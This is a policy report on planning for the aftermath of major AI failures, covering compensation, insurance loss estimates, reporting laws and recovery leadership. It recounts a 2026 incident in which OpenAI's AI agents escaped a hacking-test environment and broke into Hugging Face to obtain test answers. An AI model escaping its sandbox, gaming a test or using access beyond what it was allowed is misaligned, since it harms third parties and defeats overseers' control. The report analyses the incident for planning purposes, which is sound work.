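# Planning for the aftermath of a major AI failure: services, public information, liability and compensation

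## What follows a major AI failure, and what current plans leave out

A major artificial intelligence (AI) failure is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or breakdown harms so many people or services that ordinary complaints and court procedures cannot cope. The aftermath is the work that remains for governments, companies and courts once engineers have begun to contain the fault. They must keep services running, tell people what to do, establish what happened and who is responsible, and settle the claims of those who lost money or were injured.

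A smaller event in July 2026 gives an idea of the work. AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a firm of about 200 people whose website hosts AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a long task on its own.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed computing environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that no OpenAI employee directed the attack and that none knew about it for several days. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

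The break-in directly harmed only a handful of companies and account holders, so it was not a major AI failure in the sense above, but it created many of the same tasks. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and the work afterwards went as follows.

- By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company apologised for any disruption and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. It did not know whose agents had attacked it.
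- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had touched OpenAI's own data. This date comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in late August.
- On 19 and 20 July, after an internal security alert, OpenAI's staff stopped the test. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same break-in.
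- On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models were responsible.
- Between 23 and 25 July, OpenAI shut down the family of research models chiefly involved and locked away the files needed to run them.
- By 27 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for the full record of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.
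- On 28 and 29 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, promised to go on notifying the services' owners, and named outside reviewers. One of these was METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which investigated the agents' behaviour.
- On 10 August, a state hearing in California took up the question of whether OpenAI had been under any duty to report the event.
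- On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). California's attorney-general followed on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Nobody on this list had the job of deciding what OpenAI owed Hugging Face. Delangue asked for computing power that Hugging Face's users could use to build cyber defences, not for compensation for the company's own losses. He told CNN on 31 July that talks with OpenAI were going well, and that Hugging Face did not want to sue and lacked the legal resources or the will to do so (Novak, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, 2026). The September lawsuit would pay Hugging Face nothing even if it succeeded, because the group behind it wants a court order restraining OpenAI's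 conduct.

Information also travelled slowly. Hugging Face warned its users promptly, but OpenAI's admission came five days after that warning, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. Planners call this kind of substitute a fallback, meaning a way to deliver a service without the AI system that has failed or become unavailable. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a fallback vetted and ready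 before an incident.

### Recovery, the neglected phase

Emergency managers divide their work into four phases, a scheme that the US National Governors' Association popularised in 1979. Mitigation is work done before a disaster to make it less likely or less damaging, such as building a flood wall. Preparedness means getting ready to act, with plans, stockpiles and exercises. Response is the emergency work in the hours and days when people are still in danger. Recovery is the work of restoring services, livelihoods and trust afterwards.

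AI researchers use "mitigation" differently, usually to mean any step that reduces harm, including steps taken after the event. A reader who sees the word in an AI safety plan can easily assume that the plan covers recovery when it does not.

Claire Rubin, a US researcher on emergency management, called long-term recovery "the neglected component of emergency management" in the title of a 2009 article. She argued that knowledge and public policy on recovery lagged behind those on the other phases. This is probably because response is short and visible, and fire and police services are responsible for it. Recovery continues for years after public attention has moved elsewhere, and the work is divided among housing offices, insurers, banks and courts, few of which regard themselves as emergency services. The US government adopted a Federal Response Plan in 1992 but had no national framework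 for recovery until 2011.

Recovery is harder still when somebody caused the disaster. Technological disasters, such as the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 and the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, are caused by human-made systems, so there is someone to blame and sue. After a hurricane, governments commonly pay relief without establishing fault. After an oil spill, the public expects the company to pay, and the company has reason to dispute how much it owes. Payment is delayed until the dispute is settled, and the lawsuits can themselves prolong people's distress. In 1983 the psychologists Andrew Baum, Raymond Fleming and Laura Davidson argued that a technological disaster, unlike a storm, is a loss of control over something people thought they had mastered, and that it often has no clear low point after which victims can tell that the worst is over.

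Natural and technological disasters can overlap. Hurricane Katrina was a storm, but much of New Orleans flooded because its levees failed. A major AI failure would nearly always be technological, but it may be unclear whose system caused it. Everyone could see whose tanker had run aground in Alaska, whereas Hugging Face's staff reconstructed an attack of more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know whose model had carried it out. They found out only when OpenAI compared its own files with theirs.

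### Do AI safety plans stop at containment?

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. It contains twelve main recommendations in three groups.

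The first group is about detection. Governments should agree with developers (the companies that build and supply AI models) on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. Developers and researchers should improve the tests that give early warning. Governments should also make sure that all parties share information, including who holds large amounts of computing power.

Developers should write and rehearse escalation protocols, which set out how a warning reaches people with the power to act. Governments should consider making it compulsory to report risks and incidents, and should give developers' employees protected channels for raising the alarm. Developers, government departments and the public institutes that test AI models should coordinate across sectors and borders.

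The last five recommendations cover containment. Developers should prepare containment measures that work fast and adapt to circumstances, and join others in researching better ones. Developers, outside researchers and the public institutes should prioritize safety work, including structured and validated arguments that a system is safe. Governments should help protect models from theft and work with developers to build a stronger safety culture.

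None of the twelve concerns compensating people, telling the public what to do, or keeping a service running while its AI system is switched off. This is a little surprising, since Somani and colleagues introduce the problem by warning of "widespread disruptions across essential services and infrastructure networks". But they set out to write about emergencies, and they found the earlier stages unfinished, without even a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Planners who haven't agreed on that threshold are unlikely to have worked out who pays afterwards.

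OpenAI's plan of August 2026 has the advantage of following a real incident. Its four parts are security and containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) and incident response. Under incident response, OpenAI promises to define which kinds of model behaviour must trigger escalation, set out how staff pass on warnings, name the teams that must take part, and settle who may make major decisions. Those decisions include pausing an activity, isolating systems, "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" and approving restoration. The plan therefore touches on information and recovery, but the notices go to affected parties rather than the general public, and restoration covers only OpenAI's own activities. Neither the four parts nor the four promises on incident response include compensation.

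Legislators have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. But LawAI, a legal research institute, examined the California law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, and found it "far from clear" whether the break-in triggered a duty to report.

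The criticism that planning stops at containment is therefore correct about payment and almost entirely correct about continuity of service. It is less accurate about information, because OpenAI's plan at least provides for someone to decide on notification, and in July the company told more people about the break-in than any law clearly required. Two plans and one state law are limited evidence for judging a whole field, but none of the three covers payment.

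### How organisations have responded so far

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines actual responses to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three public repositories and one news article for each entry. Of these entries, 7,027 came from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository. A language model read each article and listed what anyone had done in response. It found at least one action in 6,902 articles and classified 6,893 of these, giving each up to five labels.

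The labels fall under eight headings. Four come from an earlier scheme by researchers at MIT: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Popchanovska and colleagues added four more because the articles kept describing responses that had no separate heading in the older scheme: restrictions on the system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. The table shows the share of classified records with each of the labels most relevant to an aftermath. A record can have several labels.

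| Reported response | Lowest and highest share across the three repositories |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or enforcement action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial and market measures, including compensation | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support, including help for victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% |

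Fewer than one record in six falls under the financial heading, and even that share overstates how often victims were paid. The heading also covers measures that don't compensate victims, such as removing a product from app stores or refusing to sell it to the police. Journalists report settlements and lawsuits more readily than quiet repairs, which raises the share further. Each label is also based on what an article reported, which may have been a promise the company never kept.

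Denial is probably more common than the table suggests. It appears in 288 records, about 4% of those classified, but Popchanovska and colleagues point out that a company that says nothing rarely generates an article. How often companies stay silent after an AI incident remains unknown. The 2,803 entries for which the model returned "No mitigation taken" don't measure this, because the researchers had told the model to give the same answer for articles that described no AI incident. The proportion of such entries ranges from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the OECD's monitor, and a gap that wide more likely reflects what each repository collects than how often companies stay silent.

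One payment in the study went to a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, and the airline said it would comply. The ordinary procedure worked in this case, but it would not work for a million passengers at once. Because each record in the study is one news article, the study provides little evidence about what would work at that scale.

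### Remedy as a separate task

In AI policy, the idea that this later work is a task in its own right goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and four co-authors. They observed that controlling which AI capabilities exist, and who has them, gets harder as more developers become able to build them, so society also has to reduce the harm from capabilities already in circulation. They sorted the ways of doing this by where they interrupt the path from use to damage. Avoiding means making a harmful use less likely, defending means stopping that use from causing its first harm, and remedying means limiting the damage that spreads from that first harm.

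For an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers, avoidance includes criminal penalties that may deter the attacker, and defence includes well-maintained software that keeps the attacker out. Remedy includes paper records that let doctors go on treating patients, and money for a patient whose operation came too late. Succeeding at one of these does not achieve the others. Nearly everything in the RAND recommendations is avoidance or defence.

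### The case for spending on prevention instead

One objection to paying for aftermath planning is that the same money might prevent the failure, and the Hugging Face breach gives this objection some force. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Stopping it would have delayed some research, but it might have prevented the events of the following five months. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

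The objection is also a moral one. Money cannot bring back the dead or make leaked medical records secret again. A government used to discussing compensation may come to see such harms as acceptable, and a developer that expects the public to pay may take less care.

These are good reasons to put prevention first, but weaker reasons not to plan for the aftermath at all. Somani and colleagues, who want far more work on containment, warn that it may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Relying on prevention alone would require more confidence that it will work. The two kinds of work also don't need quite the same people. Containment needs security engineers and AI researchers, while an aftermath plan mostly takes up the time of civil servants, lawyers, benefit offices and banks. They do compete for ministers' limited attention. Some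 spending serves both, since investigators and engineers can use the same logs to work out whom to compensate and what to fix. The worry about careless developers is real, but it matters more for deciding who should pay for a compensation scheme than for deciding whether to have one.

How much planning is worthwhile depends on the size of the event. A plan is worth preparing if the chance of the event, multiplied by the loss the plan would avert, exceeds the cost of preparing it. For one misinformed airline passenger, a plan averts almost nothing because a tribunal already exists. In an event the size of the Hugging Face break-in, a few companies can negotiate with one another, and modest preparations would have helped most: a named contact at each firm, an agreement to share logs, and an agreed way of valuing losses.

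The case for planning is strongest when there are too many victims for the courts to handle, but the government, banks and communications networks still work or will work again within weeks. Most of the loss may come after the technical fault, as people who cannot pay rent are evicted or small firms run out of cash, and timely help can prevent much of it. Planning still matters when people die, because compensation can keep their children housed.

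The case for aftermath planning weakens quickly beyond that range. If an AI failure destroyed the institutions needed to identify and pay claimants, a compensation scheme would be worthless, though stored food, paper records and local organisation might still save lives. Aftermath planning cannot help with human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, so all effort on those outcomes should go into prevention.

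## Choosing the failures to plan for and estimating the losses

Planners cannot prepare separately for every way an AI system might fail, but failures with quite different technical causes can require much the same response. That response depends on who the victims are, whether they know about the harm, and how fast their claims arrive. Major AI failures fall into roughly four kinds when sorted by these three factors.

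### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure to plan for is a sudden outage of a widely used model. It would first harm the businesses and public bodies that depend on the model, and then their customers. They would notice within hours, and many would claim within weeks under contracts and insurance policies, as happened after the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024. An outage could have a very large number of victims, because three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other companies build products), according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 cloud-computing outage in Northern Virginia gives a rough idea of the cost. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of $581 million for insured losses alone.

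When AI agents damage third parties, the victims may never have dealt with the developer or with the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or service. Some victims notice the damage quickly but cannot tell who caused it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Others do not notice it at all. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, but some owners of the affected systems may not have looked. Claims therefore tend to come first from people who noticed the damage themselves and later from people whom investigators had to notify.

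Wrong automated decisions can go unnoticed for years. The victims are people subject to an organisation's routine decisions, such as benefit claimants, borrowers and employees. Each sees only their own case and may believe the organisation when it insists that the computer is right, as many did in Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Few people claim until a court or an inquiry finds the fault, and then years' worth of claims arrive together.

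When an AI failure kills and injures people, the injured and the bereaved know about the harm at once, but not always that an AI system contributed to it. The system's role is much easier to see in a driverless car crash than in a wrong dose on a hospital chart. Full claims take months or years because doctors must assess lasting injuries and families must find lawyers, but funeral bills and lost wages are immediate. So far the lawsuits concern individual deaths. S&P Global reports several suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. It quotes the head of Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance, as saying that many insurers do not know they could be exposed to such claims.

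One event can belong to more than one kind, since a long enough outage at a hospital will injure people. Insurers divide failures differently. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four scenarios in September 2026: a payment fraud using a deepfake (a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person), a data breach, a defective output that costs a third party money, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Each scenario involves different insurance policies (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). These categories are a sensible way for an underwriter to sort claims, but they are less useful for a recovery plan because "defective output" covers both a mistake that a customer spots the same day and one that nobody finds for a decade.

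### What the record of incidents and lawsuits shows

The natural way to estimate future losses is to look at past ones. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND (16 September 2026), does this by examining 713 public incidents involving generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code) and 249 lawsuits. According to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accuse developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly.

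People thus report one kind of harm most often and sue most often over another. Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers barely appear in the data yet. Only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits involve anything else, and these would include most failures of the four kinds above. Deepfake frauds can be costly (a firm in Hong Kong lost about $25 million to one in 2024), but each usually has a single victim, whom the police and banks already know how to deal with.

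Even these shares vary between studies. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 generative-AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, about 23% of them patent and copyright claims, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The two studies use different categories, but the gap between 23% and 60% is too wide for a planner to rely on either figure.

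The way incidents are reported also distorts the counts. The RAND incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which relies on voluntary reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of each entry in the same database separately, so it misses harm that builds up across many events. Wrong decisions that nobody has noticed cannot appear in the database. Insurers' files do not fill the gap. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in an annual survey by Allianz, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in the company's claims data, partly because insurers file AI losses under headings such as cyber or product liability. An Allianz specialist said in the company's November report that confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026).

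Better reporting would still reveal little about rare, very large losses. Suppose the 713 incidents were a random sample and none was a major failure. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not occurred in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Major failures could therefore make up as many as 3/713 of all incidents, or about one in 240. In a year with 10,000 incidents, the sample would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 40 major failures.

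A single large event can also distort the average. If each of the 713 incidents had cost $100,000, the total would have been about $71 million. Adding one event that cost $800 million would raise the average loss from $100,000 to about $1.2 million, so insurance prices based on the earlier average would be too low by a factor of about twelve.

Large losses happen when many smaller ones occur together, and Romanosky and Robinson describe several ways this could happen. An attacker may exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once. A shared model or cloud provider may fail. In what Romanosky and Robinson call a legal shock, a court may rule against a practice that many companies have followed for years. Planners can build a scenario around any of these events without waiting for it to happen.

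### Pricing events that have not happened

The US government has estimated losses this way for a decade. Under a 2002 law, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program reimburses private insurers for part of what they pay out after an attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism. (The program was due to expire at the end of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).) There have been too few attacks for insurers to predict losses from past claims. So the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office sends insurers a compulsory questionnaire each year, known as the data call. Since 2017, every data call has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack.

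The exercise uses a new scenario each time, and in 2026 insurers had about seven weeks to reply (Federal Register, 2026). They receive a location, a description of the attack, and assumptions about deaths, injuries and property damage. Each insurer calculates what it would owe under its current policies, then divides that sum among itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government. In 2025 the government's share was 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year.

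The results of the last two exercises are below, summed across insurer types from figures in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

| Who would pay | Attack in Newark, New Jersey (2025) | Attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.92 billion | $5.63 billion |
| Private reinsurers | $0.31 billion | $4.10 billion |
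| Federal government, at first | $0.28 billion | $4.85 billion |
| Total insured loss | $1.52 billion | $14.58 billion |

In the exercise, the Ashburn attack combined physical damage with a cyberattack. About $12.9 billion of the loss was cyber loss from the cloud services the data centres supported, while damage to property and injuries to workers came to about $1.6 billion. These figures are useful for planning for an AI outage because they suggest that losses among a data centre's customers could be eight times those at the site.

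In August 2026, Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A month earlier, Trout and colleagues had similarly recommended that the Federal Insurance Office commission AI catastrophe scenarios as part of the terrorism programme, and that British regulators commission them too. They argue this partly because AI agents are improving quickly. They write that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which would make it eight times longer after a year. Loss data from last year's agents would describe systems that few companies still use.

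The proposal is good, but copying the terrorism exercise exactly would miss much of the loss from an AI failure. Except in 2020, the Treasury has not asked about liability claims (claims by people a policyholder has harmed), because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack by a third party. By one estimate, such claims were 12% of the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001. They might be most of the losses from an AI failure, since victims would blame a company rather than a terrorist. Insurers would also find the questions harder to answer, because most of their policies neither mention AI losses nor exclude them. That difficulty is a reason to ask, because an insurer that cannot price a hypothetical claim will be slow to settle claims after an actual failure.

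A more important gap for a recovery planner is that insurers can report only what they would pay. A family that cannot buy food because a benefit payment is late has no policy to claim on. Somebody has to estimate victims' losses as well, by describing one event, counting the people who would suffer each type of loss, and multiplying each count by the average loss.

### The worked case: a payments failure

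The following case and its figures are invented. A payments firm pays benefits and wages on behalf of government agencies and employers. It uses AI agents that run on another company's model, so the payments firm is the deployer and the other company is the developer. For 10 days the agents stop some payments and send others to the wrong accounts. The failure leaves 2 million people waiting for an average of $600 each.

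Most of them get their money late and recover, but about 100,000 people, or one in 20, suffer knock-on losses averaging $4,000 because a landlord evicts them, a lender repossesses the car they drive to work, or a small business closes. Another 200 people die or suffer serious injury, for example because they could not pay for medicine or heating. The case assumes an average award of $2 million for these 200 people, which is not an estimate of the value of a life.

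| Type of loss | People | Average | Total | Total if knock-on losses reach twice as many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments (not a lasting loss) | 2,000,000 | $600 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Knock-on losses | 100,000 | $4,000 | $400 million | $800 million |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 200 | $2 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| **Lasting losses** | | | **$800 million** | **$1.2 billion** |

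The total excludes the late payments because the money still exists and the recipients will eventually get it. This assumes that the firm recovers or replaces whatever went to the wrong accounts. Every 1% that nobody recovers would add $12 million to the total. Interest at 5% a year on the whole $1.2 billion for 10 days would be about $1.6 million, or less than a dollar per person. But the late payments create an urgent need for cash, since somebody must find up to $1.2 billion within days, even though most of it will come back.

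Doubling the number of people with knock-on losses raises lasting losses by half, to $1.2 billion, which happens to equal the total of the late payments. The number of people with knock-on losses is easy to get wrong because it depends on how many recipients have savings, whether rent falls due during those 10 days, and how patient landlords and lenders are. Each extra percentage point of the 2 million adds 20,000 people and $80 million. A quick response can also reduce this number more than any other in the estimate, so a planner should spend more effort on it than on refining the $600.

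The count of deaths is also uncertain because deaths caused by the failure would be hard to distinguish from other deaths. At the US death rate of roughly 9 per 1,000 people a year, about 500 of the 2 million would die in any 10 days even without the failure. Many families would not know whether the failure had caused their relative's death.

Nobody knows the probability of the event, and none of this requires it. A planner can instead work out how likely the event would have to be for a plan to be worth its cost. If a plan costs $1 million a year and would avert a quarter of the lasting losses, or $200 million, it pays for itself when the chance of the event exceeds 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. If the knock-on losses were doubled, the threshold would fall to about once in 300 years.

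This case combines damage by AI agents with a loss of service and some deaths. Its victims quickly find out that their money is missing, so it is a poor test of whether a plan could cope with wrong decisions that are discovered years later. A government that adopts this case also needs at least one scenario in which the harm emerges slowly.

### Signs of badly chosen scenarios

Some lists of scenarios contain only spectacular events, such as an engineered pandemic, a collapsed power grid or an AI system beyond human control. Officials who plan only for these will have no claim form for a tenant whose wages went to a stranger. They are also likely to overlook a benefit system that underpays people a little every month, because it never looks like an emergency. Spectacular events still deserve attention because the losses could be so large. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with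 about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. The direct damage alone would be about 125 times the lasting losses in the worked case.

Other plans rate each scenario "high" or "critical", or give a single sum of money, without ever counting the victims. Planners can't work out from either how many staff the aftermath would need. Lasting losses of $800 million could mean 400 deaths at $2 million each, or 200,000 people who have lost $4,000 each. Handling the deaths would take a few dozen experienced lawyers and doctors, while the smaller losses would need an office that can handle 500 times as many claims.

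## Deciding who leads and when recovery powers begin

Somebody has to open that office, staff it and tell other organisations what to do, but in the worked case nobody clearly has the authority. Benefit agencies are responsible for benefits, employers for wages, a financial regulator for the payments firm, and a cybersecurity agency for any break-in. The developer may be in another country. Each can act within its own area, but no single body is responsible for some of the urgent decisions. On the second day, for instance, someone must decide whether to pay everyone the same amount as last month or wait until engineers have checked the records. Paying at once sends some money to the wrong people, while waiting leaves others unable to pay their rent. The payments firm, which has the records, has no right to spend public money, and the benefit agencies that have the money may lack usable records.

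A recovery lead is the named official or body with authority over the aftermath across agencies and companies. Governments can argue for months about who this should be before an event and do little harm, but the same delay during an event hurts the people waiting for help. In the worked case, if payments fall due evenly over the 10 days, another 200,000 people miss theirs every day.

### What the reporting laws require

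A government can appoint a recovery lead only after it learns of the failure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places a reporting duty on "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
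- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk".

The last of these has a two-part definition. First, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it.

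The worked case passes the size test because 200 people die or are seriously injured, even though its $800 million of lasting losses is below $1 billion. It may well fail the conduct test. Agents that send wages to the wrong account by mistake have not obviously stolen anything or escaped anyone's control, so lawyers could reasonably tell the developer that it need not report. In any case, nobody would know for weeks that the number of victims had passed 50. The payments firm, which would notice the trouble first, has no duty under this law unless it also trains frontier models.

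New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, so it would understand a payments failure better than most. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires large developers to give that office three named contacts. This small provision would have saved time in July 2026, when OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as an ordinary customer.

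The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The company that puts such a system into service under its own name must report serious incidents, so in the worked case the duty would probably fall on the payments firm. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must report to the Commission's AI Office.

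| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | Review the report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | Review the report and consider sending it to the attorney-general |
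| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights under EU law | National market surveillance authority | Take product-safety measures within 7 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Nothing specific |

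Amendments in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then. Even after that, it may not cover the worked case, since a system that only pays out benefits officials have already approved may not be high-risk. Financial firms also report most computer failures under a different EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They must also report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The financial law sets much shorter deadlines. A firm must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In Europe, the earliest official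 warning of the worked case would therefore probably come through financial regulation rather than AI law.

Developers do not always report incidents, even when they may have a duty to. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The EU AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to trigger the duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

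### Why a report does not start a recovery

Even when a developer reports on time, the report may not lead to help for victims. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It is not required to pass the report on, and no agency that receives it has to help the victims. New York's office has similar discretion. The EU rule comes closest to a duty to act, but its measures are those for a dangerous product, such as withdrawing it from sale.

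For chemical spills, by contrast, the California Legislature's *Government Code* requires the same office to "immediately inform" a list of agencies when it hears of a spill. A similar sentence in SB 53, naming the agencies responsible for benefits, banking and public health, would cost almost nothing. It would not start a recovery, but it would alert the people who could start one that they might have to.

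### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these as areas that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". The listing does not settle who does what. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) is therefore generous in describing China, largely because of that entry, as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

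More detail appears in guidelines for companies offering generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. They divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. In China's general emergency system, which also has four levels, the level mainly decides how senior a government takes command, from the county up to the province or the State Council. The guidelines also follow the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law:

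- In prevention and preparedness, companies should invest in plans and staff before anything goes wrong.
- In monitoring and early warning, they should watch continuously for trouble, preferably with automated checks on what goes into and comes out of their models.
- In response and rescue, they should act swiftly on an emergency they have identified.
- In recovery and reconstruction, they should assess how well they responded.

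For an AI company, recovery mostly means reviewing its own performance. The general law requires much more of governments. The county where an emergency happens must act at once and report to higher authorities, and local governments must then assess the losses and plan relief, compensation and resettlement. If Chinese officials treated a payments failure as an emergency under this law, someone would have a legal duty to begin recovery. None of the American or European AI laws above creates such a duty. No major AI failure has yet shown whether Chinese officials would apply the law this way.

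### Proposals for Australia and the United States

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to managing AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each type of hazard, but does not list AI as a hazard. An article in The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, predicts that officials will fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which the framework defines as events affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. That definition does not cover a chatbot that coaches someone in making a biological weapon. The article therefore proposes listing AI as a separate hazard, with a plan that sets out in advance who may order a company to pause a service or restrict a model.

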